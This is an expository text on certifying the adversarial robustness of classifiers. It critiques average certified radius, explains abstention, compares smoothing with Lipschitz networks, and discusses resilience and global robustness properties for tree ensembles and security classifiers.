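Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a constant classifier can reach an arbitrarily high average certified radius if the number of samples is large enough. Their example compares two classifiers on two equally common classes, with σ = 1. The constant classifier is right on half of the instances, while the other is right on all of them, and its base classifier gives the correct class to 90% of the noisy copies of each instance.

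| Noisy samples per instance | Constant classifier | Classifier that is right on every instance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking switches twice as the number of samples grows, even though neither classifier changes. The constant classifier always ranks higher beyond 200 samples, and with the usual 100,000 its average is about 1.9, compared with 1.26 for the other classifier. Certified accuracy makes the comparison clearer. The constant classifier scores 50% at radii of both 1 and 1.5, while the other scores 100% at 1 but 0% at 1.5, because none of its certificates extend that far.

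The average radius favours instances that are already easy because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues show that this has affected how researchers train classifiers. Compared with simple training on noisy images, newer methods raised p_A on easy images and lowered it on hard ones. To test the explanation, Sun and colleagues designed a method that deliberately neglects hard images. It discards them partway through training, trains more often on the easiest images, and searches for noise that still causes errors on those easiest images.

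The table compares certified accuracy (in percent) on CIFAR-10 for σ = 0.5. CAT-RS had the highest average certified radius of the earlier methods. The constant classifier's figures follow from the formula for the largest radius.

| Training method | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
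| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Neglecting hard images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |
| Constant classifier | 0.19 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Of the three trained classifiers, the one whose training neglected hard images had the highest average and the lowest accuracy. The gains at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress, but the average does not show the accuracy lost in achieving those gains. Certified accuracy can also favour a constant classifier at large radii, which at a radius of 1.5 scores slightly higher than the network trained only on noisy images.

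Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences. Ten proposed customised models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average certified radius but did not improve certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the distribution of p_A over the test set. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) still reports the average certified radius, alongside certified accuracy.

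### Letting the classifier abstain

If an attacker can move any input slightly in any direction, only a constant classifier can be stable on every input. Leino and colleagues avoid this limit by adding an output, ⊥, which means that the network makes no prediction. They call a classifier globally robust for a distance ε if, for any two inputs at most ε apart, it assigns both the same class or outputs ⊥ for at least one of them. The output can then change from one class to another along a path of inputs by passing through ⊥, provided the ⊥ region between the classes is more than ε wide.

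Their network treats ⊥ as an extra class with its own score. Let c be the class with the highest ordinary score, and let K_i bound how fast the score of class i can change. The score for ⊥ is the largest value, over all other classes i, of

f_i(x) + (K_i + K_c) × ε.

The score for ⊥ is the highest a rival's score could get relative to class c's after the worst possible input change of size ε. Suppose two classes have scores of 3 and 1.2, and each score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the gap between them can change by at most 4. For ε = 0.4, the score for ⊥ is 1.2 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.8, which is below 3, so the network predicts the first class. For ε = 0.5, it is 3.2, so the network outputs ⊥.

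Whenever the new network predicts a class rather than ⊥, the original network is stable within distance ε of that input. Computing the score for ⊥ with ε/2 instead is enough to make the new network globally robust for ε, because two inputs with different predicted classes must be more than ε apart if the original network is stable within ε/2 of both.

Calzavara and colleagues describe a version that works for any classifier. It keeps the original prediction wherever a verifier has proved stability and returns ⊥ everywhere else. In the running example, the tree would return ⊥ on (8,6) and (10.5,6) and keep its other six predictions, including the wrong one on (5,9).

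This guarantee is weaker than stability because an attacker can still turn a prediction into ⊥. For example, the tree is robust on (12,7), but the attacker can move that instance to (12,8), where the tree is unstable and the new classifier outputs ⊥. Cohen and colleagues describe the same weakness in smoothing, since an attacker can often force an abstention by moving an input to a point where the top two classes are almost equally likely. Abstentions are a serious problem if the system has to act immediately, but less so if a person can review the input.

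Leino and colleagues note that a classifier that always answers ⊥ also meets the definition of global robustness. A classifier that always predicts the same class meets it too, so allowing abstention adds a second trivial solution without removing the first. Their training method never treats ⊥ as the right answer, and their test results count only predictions that are both correct and certified.

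Leaving abstentions out of the score would reward classifiers for avoiding difficult inputs. The tree with abstention is correct on 5 of the 6 instances it answers, or 83%. A classifier that answers only on (3,2) and gets it right would score 100%. If abstentions count as failures, the tree scores 5/8 and the other classifier scores 1/8. A developer who considers an abstention less harmful than an error can report the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions separately.

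The abstention rate can also depend on the available computation. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images with 100 noisy copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing and networks with a known Lipschitz constant are the leading approaches against L2 attackers, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The table compares Hu and colleagues' results for the second approach, published in January 2026, with those for Sun and colleagues' smoothing method, which appeared at a 2025 conference. Accuracy figures are percentages.

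| Images | Method | L2 radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network | 0.28 | 92.7 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 76.6 | 69.1 |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 64.2 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 55.5 | 43.8 |

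On CIFAR-10, the two methods have similar certified accuracy at these radii, but the Lipschitz network is much more accurate on unaltered images. The network has 512 million parameters and was trained partly on artificially generated images. Without these images, larger networks became more accurate but their certified accuracy fell. Hu and colleagues now certify 81.7% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.14, up from the 58.4% that Leino and colleagues certified in 2021.

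On ImageNet, smoothing remains far ahead of Lipschitz networks. Even the 2019 version by Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at a radius of 1, compared with 22.4% for the new Lipschitz network. However, the Lipschitz certificate has no sampling error and needs only one run of the network, whereas smoothing needs thousands. The two ImageNet rows for Lipschitz networks describe separate models, and the one trained for the larger radius is 16 points less accurate.

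Denoisers have also improved smoothing. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before the base classifier sees the image, so developers can start from an existing classifier. They also train the classifier to withstand the denoiser's errors. Attention layers, the main component of most language models, are a problem for the Lipschitz approach because their rate of change has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, a network built from these layers, with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

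For a new, unlabelled photograph, certified accuracy gives only a range for the chance that a certified prediction is correct. Hu and colleagues' ImageNet model for a radius of 0.14 makes correct, certified predictions on 41.2% of images and wrong predictions on 43%. The share of its certified predictions that are correct could therefore be anywhere from 49%, if all the wrong predictions have certificates, to 100%, if none do. The true figure is probably well above 49%, since networks tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong. A developer can calculate it on the test set by also counting the wrong predictions that receive certificates.

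## Guarantees for inputs near the test set

A robustness rate describes only the instances in one test set, even if a sound and complete verifier has checked every one of them. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara and colleagues object that a slightly different sample can give a very different rate. They illustrate this with the example tree and an L1 attacker with a limit of 0.75. On one set of ten instances, the tree has an accuracy of 0.9 and a robustness rate of 0.7. On a second set close to the first, its accuracy is still 0.9 but its robustness rate is only 0.4, because more of the instances are near enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to move them across it.

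The eight instances from earlier show the same effect under the usual attacker, who can change one feature by at most 1. If (12,7) had been (12,7.1), the attacker could have raised x₂ past 8, and the robustness rate would have been 4/8 instead of 5/8. If (8,6) had been (8,6.1), the attacker could not have lowered x₂ to 5, and the rate would have been 6/8. Accuracy is 6/8 in all three cases.

### Resilience

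Calzavara and colleagues treat each test instance x as one of many similar inputs that could have been sampled in its place. They call the set of these inputs the neighbourhood, N(x), and in their experiments it contains everything within an L∞ distance ε of x. A classifier g is resilient on x if

g is robust on x, and g is stable on every z in N(x).

The resilience rate is the share of test instances on which g is resilient, so it can't exceed the robustness rate. With ε = 0.5, the example tree is resilient on four of the eight instances: (3,2), (14,3), (15,12) and (4,12). It is robust on (12,7) but not resilient there, because the neighbourhood contains (12,7.1). The resilience rate is therefore 4/8, and it doesn't change if (12,7) or (8,6) moves by 0.1 as above. However, a classifier that always predicts +1 also has a resilience rate of 4/8, since it is stable everywhere and correct on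 half the instances.

The definition requires a correct prediction only on x because nobody has labelled the other inputs in N(x). Their labels may differ from that of x, since a real boundary between classes may run through the neighbourhood. Suppose the attacker can change only x₂, and a classifier predicts +1 when x₁ > 10 and −1 otherwise. This classifier is stable everywhere, so it is resilient on (10.2,3) if the true label there is +1. It predicts −1 for the neighbour (9.9,3), which may well be correct.

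### Finding the unstable inputs

The neighbourhood N(x) of a test input x contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier can't check them one at a time. Calzavara and colleagues analyse the classifier once, without any test data, and mark the parts of the feature space where it may be unstable. The classifier is resilient on x if it is robust on x and N(x) does not overlap any marked part.

For a decision tree, the analysis works out which inputs can reach each node and at what cost. It stores the results as symbolic attacks, each consisting of a box of original inputs, a box of altered versions and a cost. In the running example, changing either feature costs 1 and the budget is 1:

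1. Every input reaches the first test, x₁ ≤ 10, at no cost.
2. Inputs with x₁ ≤ 10 pass this test at no cost. If x₁ is above 10 but at most 11, the attacker can lower it to 10 or less for a cost of 1.
3. The second test on this branch is x₂ ≤ 5. If x₂ is above 5 but at most 6, the attacker can lower it to 5 or less for a cost of 1, but only with an unspent budget.

The other branch works the same way. The table shows which inputs can reach each leaf.

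| Leaf | At no cost | By changing x₁, cost 1 | By changing x₂, cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left, +1 | x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ ≤ 5 | 10 < x₁ ≤ 11, x₂ ≤ 5 | x₁ ≤ 10, 5 < x₂ ≤ 6 |
| Upper left, −1 | x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ > 5 | 10 < x₁ ≤ 11, x₂ > 5 | x₁ ≤ 10, 4 < x₂ ≤ 5 |
| Lower right, +1 | x₁ > 10, x₂ ≤ 8 | 9 < x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ ≤ 8 | x₁ > 10, 8 < x₂ ≤ 9 |
| Upper right, −1 | x₁ > 10, x₂ > 8 | 9 < x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ > 8 | x₁ > 10, 7 < x₂ ≤ 8 |

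The tree is unstable on an input that reaches one leaf at no cost and can reach a leaf with a different prediction at a cost of 1. Comparing the leaves gives six unstable regions:

| Region | Original prediction | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 10, 4 < x₂ ≤ 5 | +1 | raise x₂ |
| x₁ ≤ 10, 5 < x₂ ≤ 6 | −1 | lower x₂ |
| 9 < x₁ ≤ 10, 5 < x₂ ≤ 8 | −1 | raise x₁ |
| 10 < x₁ ≤ 11, 5 < x₂ ≤ 8 | +1 | lower x₁ |
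| x₁ > 10, 7 < x₂ ≤ 8 | +1 | raise x₂ |
| x₁ > 10, 8 < x₂ ≤ 9 | −1 | lower x₂ |

Together, these regions form a band around the step-shaped decision boundary. Of the eight test instances, only (8,6) and (10.5,6) lie inside the band, which agrees with the earlier results. The instance (12,7) lies exactly on the band's edge.

### Extending the analysis to ensembles

Calzavara and colleagues prove that the marked regions contain every input on which a tree is unstable, so the tree is stable everywhere else. They conjecture that for a single tree the analysis marks only unstable inputs, as it does in the example.

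An attack can change an ensemble's prediction only if it changes the prediction of at least one tree. The analysis therefore starts with the symbolic attacks on each tree and evaluates the ensemble on the two boxes in each attack. If the ensemble predicts the same class everywhere in both boxes, the analysis discards the attack. If the two boxes have no predicted class in common, it marks the original box as unstable. Otherwise, it splits the attack into smaller ones and checks those.

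Evaluating a whole box can make an ensemble look less stable than it is. In the earlier example with thresholds at 10, 12 and 17, the majority is always +1 for x₁ from 9 to 13. But only the tree with threshold 17 gives a single answer over that whole range, so the analysis can't determine the majority. Splitting the range at 10 makes the majority clear, because in each part two of the trees always vote +1.

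The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of trees, so the analysis may have to stop early. It then treats all unresolved pieces as unstable. This can make the resilience estimate too low but never too high.

On a diabetes dataset with eight features, using 20 threads, the analysis took less than a second for single trees, seconds for ensembles of 9 trees, and about 16 minutes for 17 trees. The estimates for 17 trees had nearly levelled off after 120 rounds of splitting, so stopping early need not reduce precision much. But preliminary experiments on MNIST, with 784 features, ran into scaling problems. The analysis needs to run only once per classifier, and its results apply to any test set.

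### Resampling the test set

Calzavara and colleagues tested their objection on four public datasets: Diabetes, Cod-RNA, Breast Cancer and Sensorless. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1. The attacker could change one feature by up to 0.03, 0.07, 0.15 or 0.20, depending on the dataset.

For each dataset, they made 100 new test sets by replacing every test instance with a random neighbour, and kept those on which accuracy stayed roughly the same. They compared standard ensembles with hardened ones trained with TREANT, an algorithm that builds trees to withstand a specified attacker. Each ensemble had seven trees. The table gives robustness rates for the largest neighbourhoods they tried.

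| Dataset | ε | Standard, original set | Standard, new sets | Hardened, original set | Hardened, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.04 | 0.649 | 0.630–0.701 | 0.714 | 0.675–0.734 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.04 | 0.686 | 0.650–0.686 | 0.714 | 0.703–0.723 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.08 | 0.926 | 0.904–0.963 | 0.956 | 0.904–0.956 |
| Sensorless | 0.06 | 0.985 | 0.975–0.989 | 0.999 | 0.962–0.999 |

The standard diabetes ensemble had the widest range of robustness rates, 0.071, but only part of that range is due to instability. Accuracy was 0.688 on the test set with the lowest robustness rate and 0.727 on the one with the highest, which accounts for 0.039 of the range.

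The diabetes test set also has only 154 instances, so sampling error alone gives a rate of 0.649 a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.72, which is wider than the range from resampling. A larger test set would do more to make this rate reliable than a study of neighbours. Cod-RNA is better evidence for the objection. Its test set has about 11,900 instances, so sampling error is below one percentage point, yet replacing instances with neighbours lowered the standard ensemble's rate by up to 3.6 points.

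### Resilience estimates

In a second experiment, Calzavara and colleagues checked each test instance's 100 nearby replacements for any on which the classifier was not robust. The share of instances with no such replacement is an upper limit on the resilience rate, and the estimate from the stability analysis is a lower limit.

| Dataset and classifier | ε | Robustness rate | Resilience, upper limit | Resilience, estimate |
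|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, standard, 7 trees | 0.01 | 0.649 | 0.636 | 0.623 |
| Diabetes, hardened, 7 trees | 0.01 | 0.714 | 0.675 | 0.662 |
| Breast Cancer, standard tree of depth 5 | 0.05 | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| Breast Cancer, hardened tree of depth 5 | 0.05 | 0.941 | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| Sensorless, standard tree of depth 5 | 0.03 | 0.933 | 0.401 | 0.399 |
| Sensorless, hardened tree of depth 5 | 0.03 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.501 |

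The two limits are close together, so the estimates are accurate. Measuring resilience can also change which classifier looks better. The hardened breast-cancer tree is more robust than the standard one but less resilient. For Sensorless, the standard tree has a much higher robustness rate, but more than half of its robust instances have a neighbour on which it is not robust.

The diabetes results look less impressive next to a constant classifier. In this dataset, 500 of the 768 people belong to one class, so a classifier that always predicts that class is robust and resilient on about 65% of instances. The standard ensemble matches the constant classifier on robustness and does slightly worse on resilience.

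### Resilience as robustness against a stronger attacker

In a common case, resilience is equivalent to robustness with a larger limit. Suppose the neighbourhood contains every input within an L∞ distance ε of x, and the attacker can move any input by an L∞ distance of up to δ, where δ is greater than zero. Then g is resilient on x exactly when it is robust on x against an attacker with a limit of ε + δ:

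1. Suppose g is robust against the stronger attacker, so it predicts the true label y everywhere within ε + δ of x. Any neighbour z is within ε of x, and any altered version of z is within δ of z. Both are therefore within ε + δ of x and get the prediction y, so g is stable on z.
2. Suppose instead that g is resilient on x, and let w be any input within ε + δ of x. The straight line from x to w contains a point z that is within ε of x and within δ of w. Since g is stable on z, g(w) = g(z).
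3. Cut the line from x to z into steps shorter than δ. All its points are in N(x), so g is stable on each of them and the prediction can't change at any step. Therefore g(z) = g(x) = y, and so g(w) = y.

The same proof works for L1 or L2 if the neighbourhood and the attacker use the same distance. A developer can then measure resilience with an ordinary robustness verifier by raising the limit, for example from 0.03 to 0.04.

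The attacker in the experiments could change only one feature, so the combined changes form a union of boxes, one per feature, rather than a single box. In each box, the chosen feature may change by up to ε + δ and the others by up to ε. With eight features, an exact verifier that accepts boxes could determine resilience by checking eight boxes per instance.

The equivalence also shows that resilience still depends on the test sample. With ε = 0.5 and the usual attacker, the example tree is resilient on (12,6.5) but not on (12,6.6). Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but describe it as much weaker than for robustness. In the L∞ case, however, a resilience rate can vary between samples just as a robustness rate with a larger limit can. The advantage of a resilience rate is that it gives a lower bound on the robustness rate of every test set made by replacing instances with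 neighbours that have the same true labels.

Resilience is more distinctive when natural variation and attacks change inputs differently. A malware author may be able only to add imports, whereas another program of the same kind might have more or fewer. N(x) can then include changes in both directions, while A(x) includes only additions. Strengthening the attacker would lose this distinction. It would also count the different predictions for (10.2,3) and (9.9,3) as a failure, although the attacker in that example can't turn one input into the other.

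The definition of resilience doesn't specify how large the neighbourhood should be. Calzavara and colleagues used values of ε from 0.01 to 0.08. In the L∞ case, a large enough ε leaves a non-constant classifier with no resilient instances, while a constant classifier keeps its full score. The shape of the neighbourhood also matters. If all features are binary, an L∞ neighbourhood with ε = 0.05 contains no real input other than x, so any loss of resilience comes from inputs that can't occur. An L0 neighbourhood would make more sense for such data. Reporting resilience for several neighbourhood sizes at least shows how much the result depends on size.

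### Requirements for every possible input

Even a large neighbourhood may not contain the inputs a classifier later receives. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) point out that malware and spam change over time, and that attackers can choose inputs unlike those in the test set. They therefore prove properties for every possible input.

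Requiring stable predictions everywhere would often leave only constant classifiers, so most of their properties limit how much the classifier's score can change. A classifier flags an input if its score is at least 0. The properties are:

- Monotonicity: raising a chosen feature never lowers the score, or never raises it.
- Stability: changing one chosen feature by any amount changes the score by at most a constant c. Unlike stability as defined earlier, this allows the prediction to change.
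- High confidence: if the classifier flags an input with at least, say, 98% confidence, changing one easily altered feature can't make it look benign.
- Redundancy: to evade a high-confidence detection, the attacker must alter features in several groups at once.
- Small neighbourhood: slightly changing any number of features changes the score by a limited amount.

Chen and colleagues based some of these requirements on attackers' costs. In 6,125 underground forum posts offering Twitter accounts for sale, accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those listed with longer names. They therefore treated name length as easy to change only for names of at least five characters.

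One training method adds one tree at a time and uses a solver to search for a pair of inputs that violates a property. For example, a detector of websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency should not give a lower score to a site that runs more background processes. If the solver finds that a site with three processes scores lower than an otherwise identical site with one, the method adds a constraint that rules out this pair and retrains the classifier. The method repeats these steps until the solver proves that no violation remains, but it reports failure if the constraints conflict.

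An ordinary XGBoost model caught 87.0% of Twitter spam accounts and flagged 2.3% of legitimate ones, but had none of the five properties. A model with all five caught 81.6% and flagged 2.4%. Training models to have these properties took a median of 29 hours for detecting spam accounts and three days for detecting spam links, compared with about a minute for ordinary models.

Calzavara and colleagues object that stability over the whole feature space is often too strong a requirement, because it essentially prevents the classifier from using features the attacker can change. The objection applies to requiring stable predictions, but Chen and colleagues' high-confidence property is weaker. Chen and colleagues trained a spam-link model with this property that used the easily altered features and caught 97.6% of spam links, while a model of the same size without those features caught 79.9%. However,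 the model with the property flagged 5.4% of legitimate links, compared with 1.5% for an ordinary model.

The guarantee applies only to inputs that the classifier flags with high confidence. A classifier that never reaches 98% confidence trivially satisfies the high-confidence property, and one that gives every input the same score satisfies all five properties.

### Measuring how much of the input space is affected

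A single violation, however obscure, breaks a property that must hold for every input. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many violations there are. A tree ensemble's thresholds divide the feature space into cells, and every input in a cell gets the same score. In the paper, a cell is sensitive if crossing a limited number of thresholds on chosen features leads to a cell whose score differs by more than a set amount.

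The example tree has six cells, because its thresholds split x₁ into two ranges and x₂ into three. If x₁ is the chosen feature, the two cells with 5 < x₂ ≤ 8 are sensitive to a change of class.

At the paper's settings, the XCount tool estimates the number of sensitive cells to within 10% with at least 90% probability. It solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes each, more than twice as many as the next best tool. The ensembles had 10 to 100 trees, and XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

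Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. But this percentage counts every cell equally, regardless of its size or how many applicants fall into it. In the example tree, one third of the cells are sensitive, but they could contain nearly all applicants or none. An earlier tool that Naik and colleagues describe searches for sensitive pairs of inputs close to the data distribution, which makes the examples more realistic but doesn't measure how common such pairs are.
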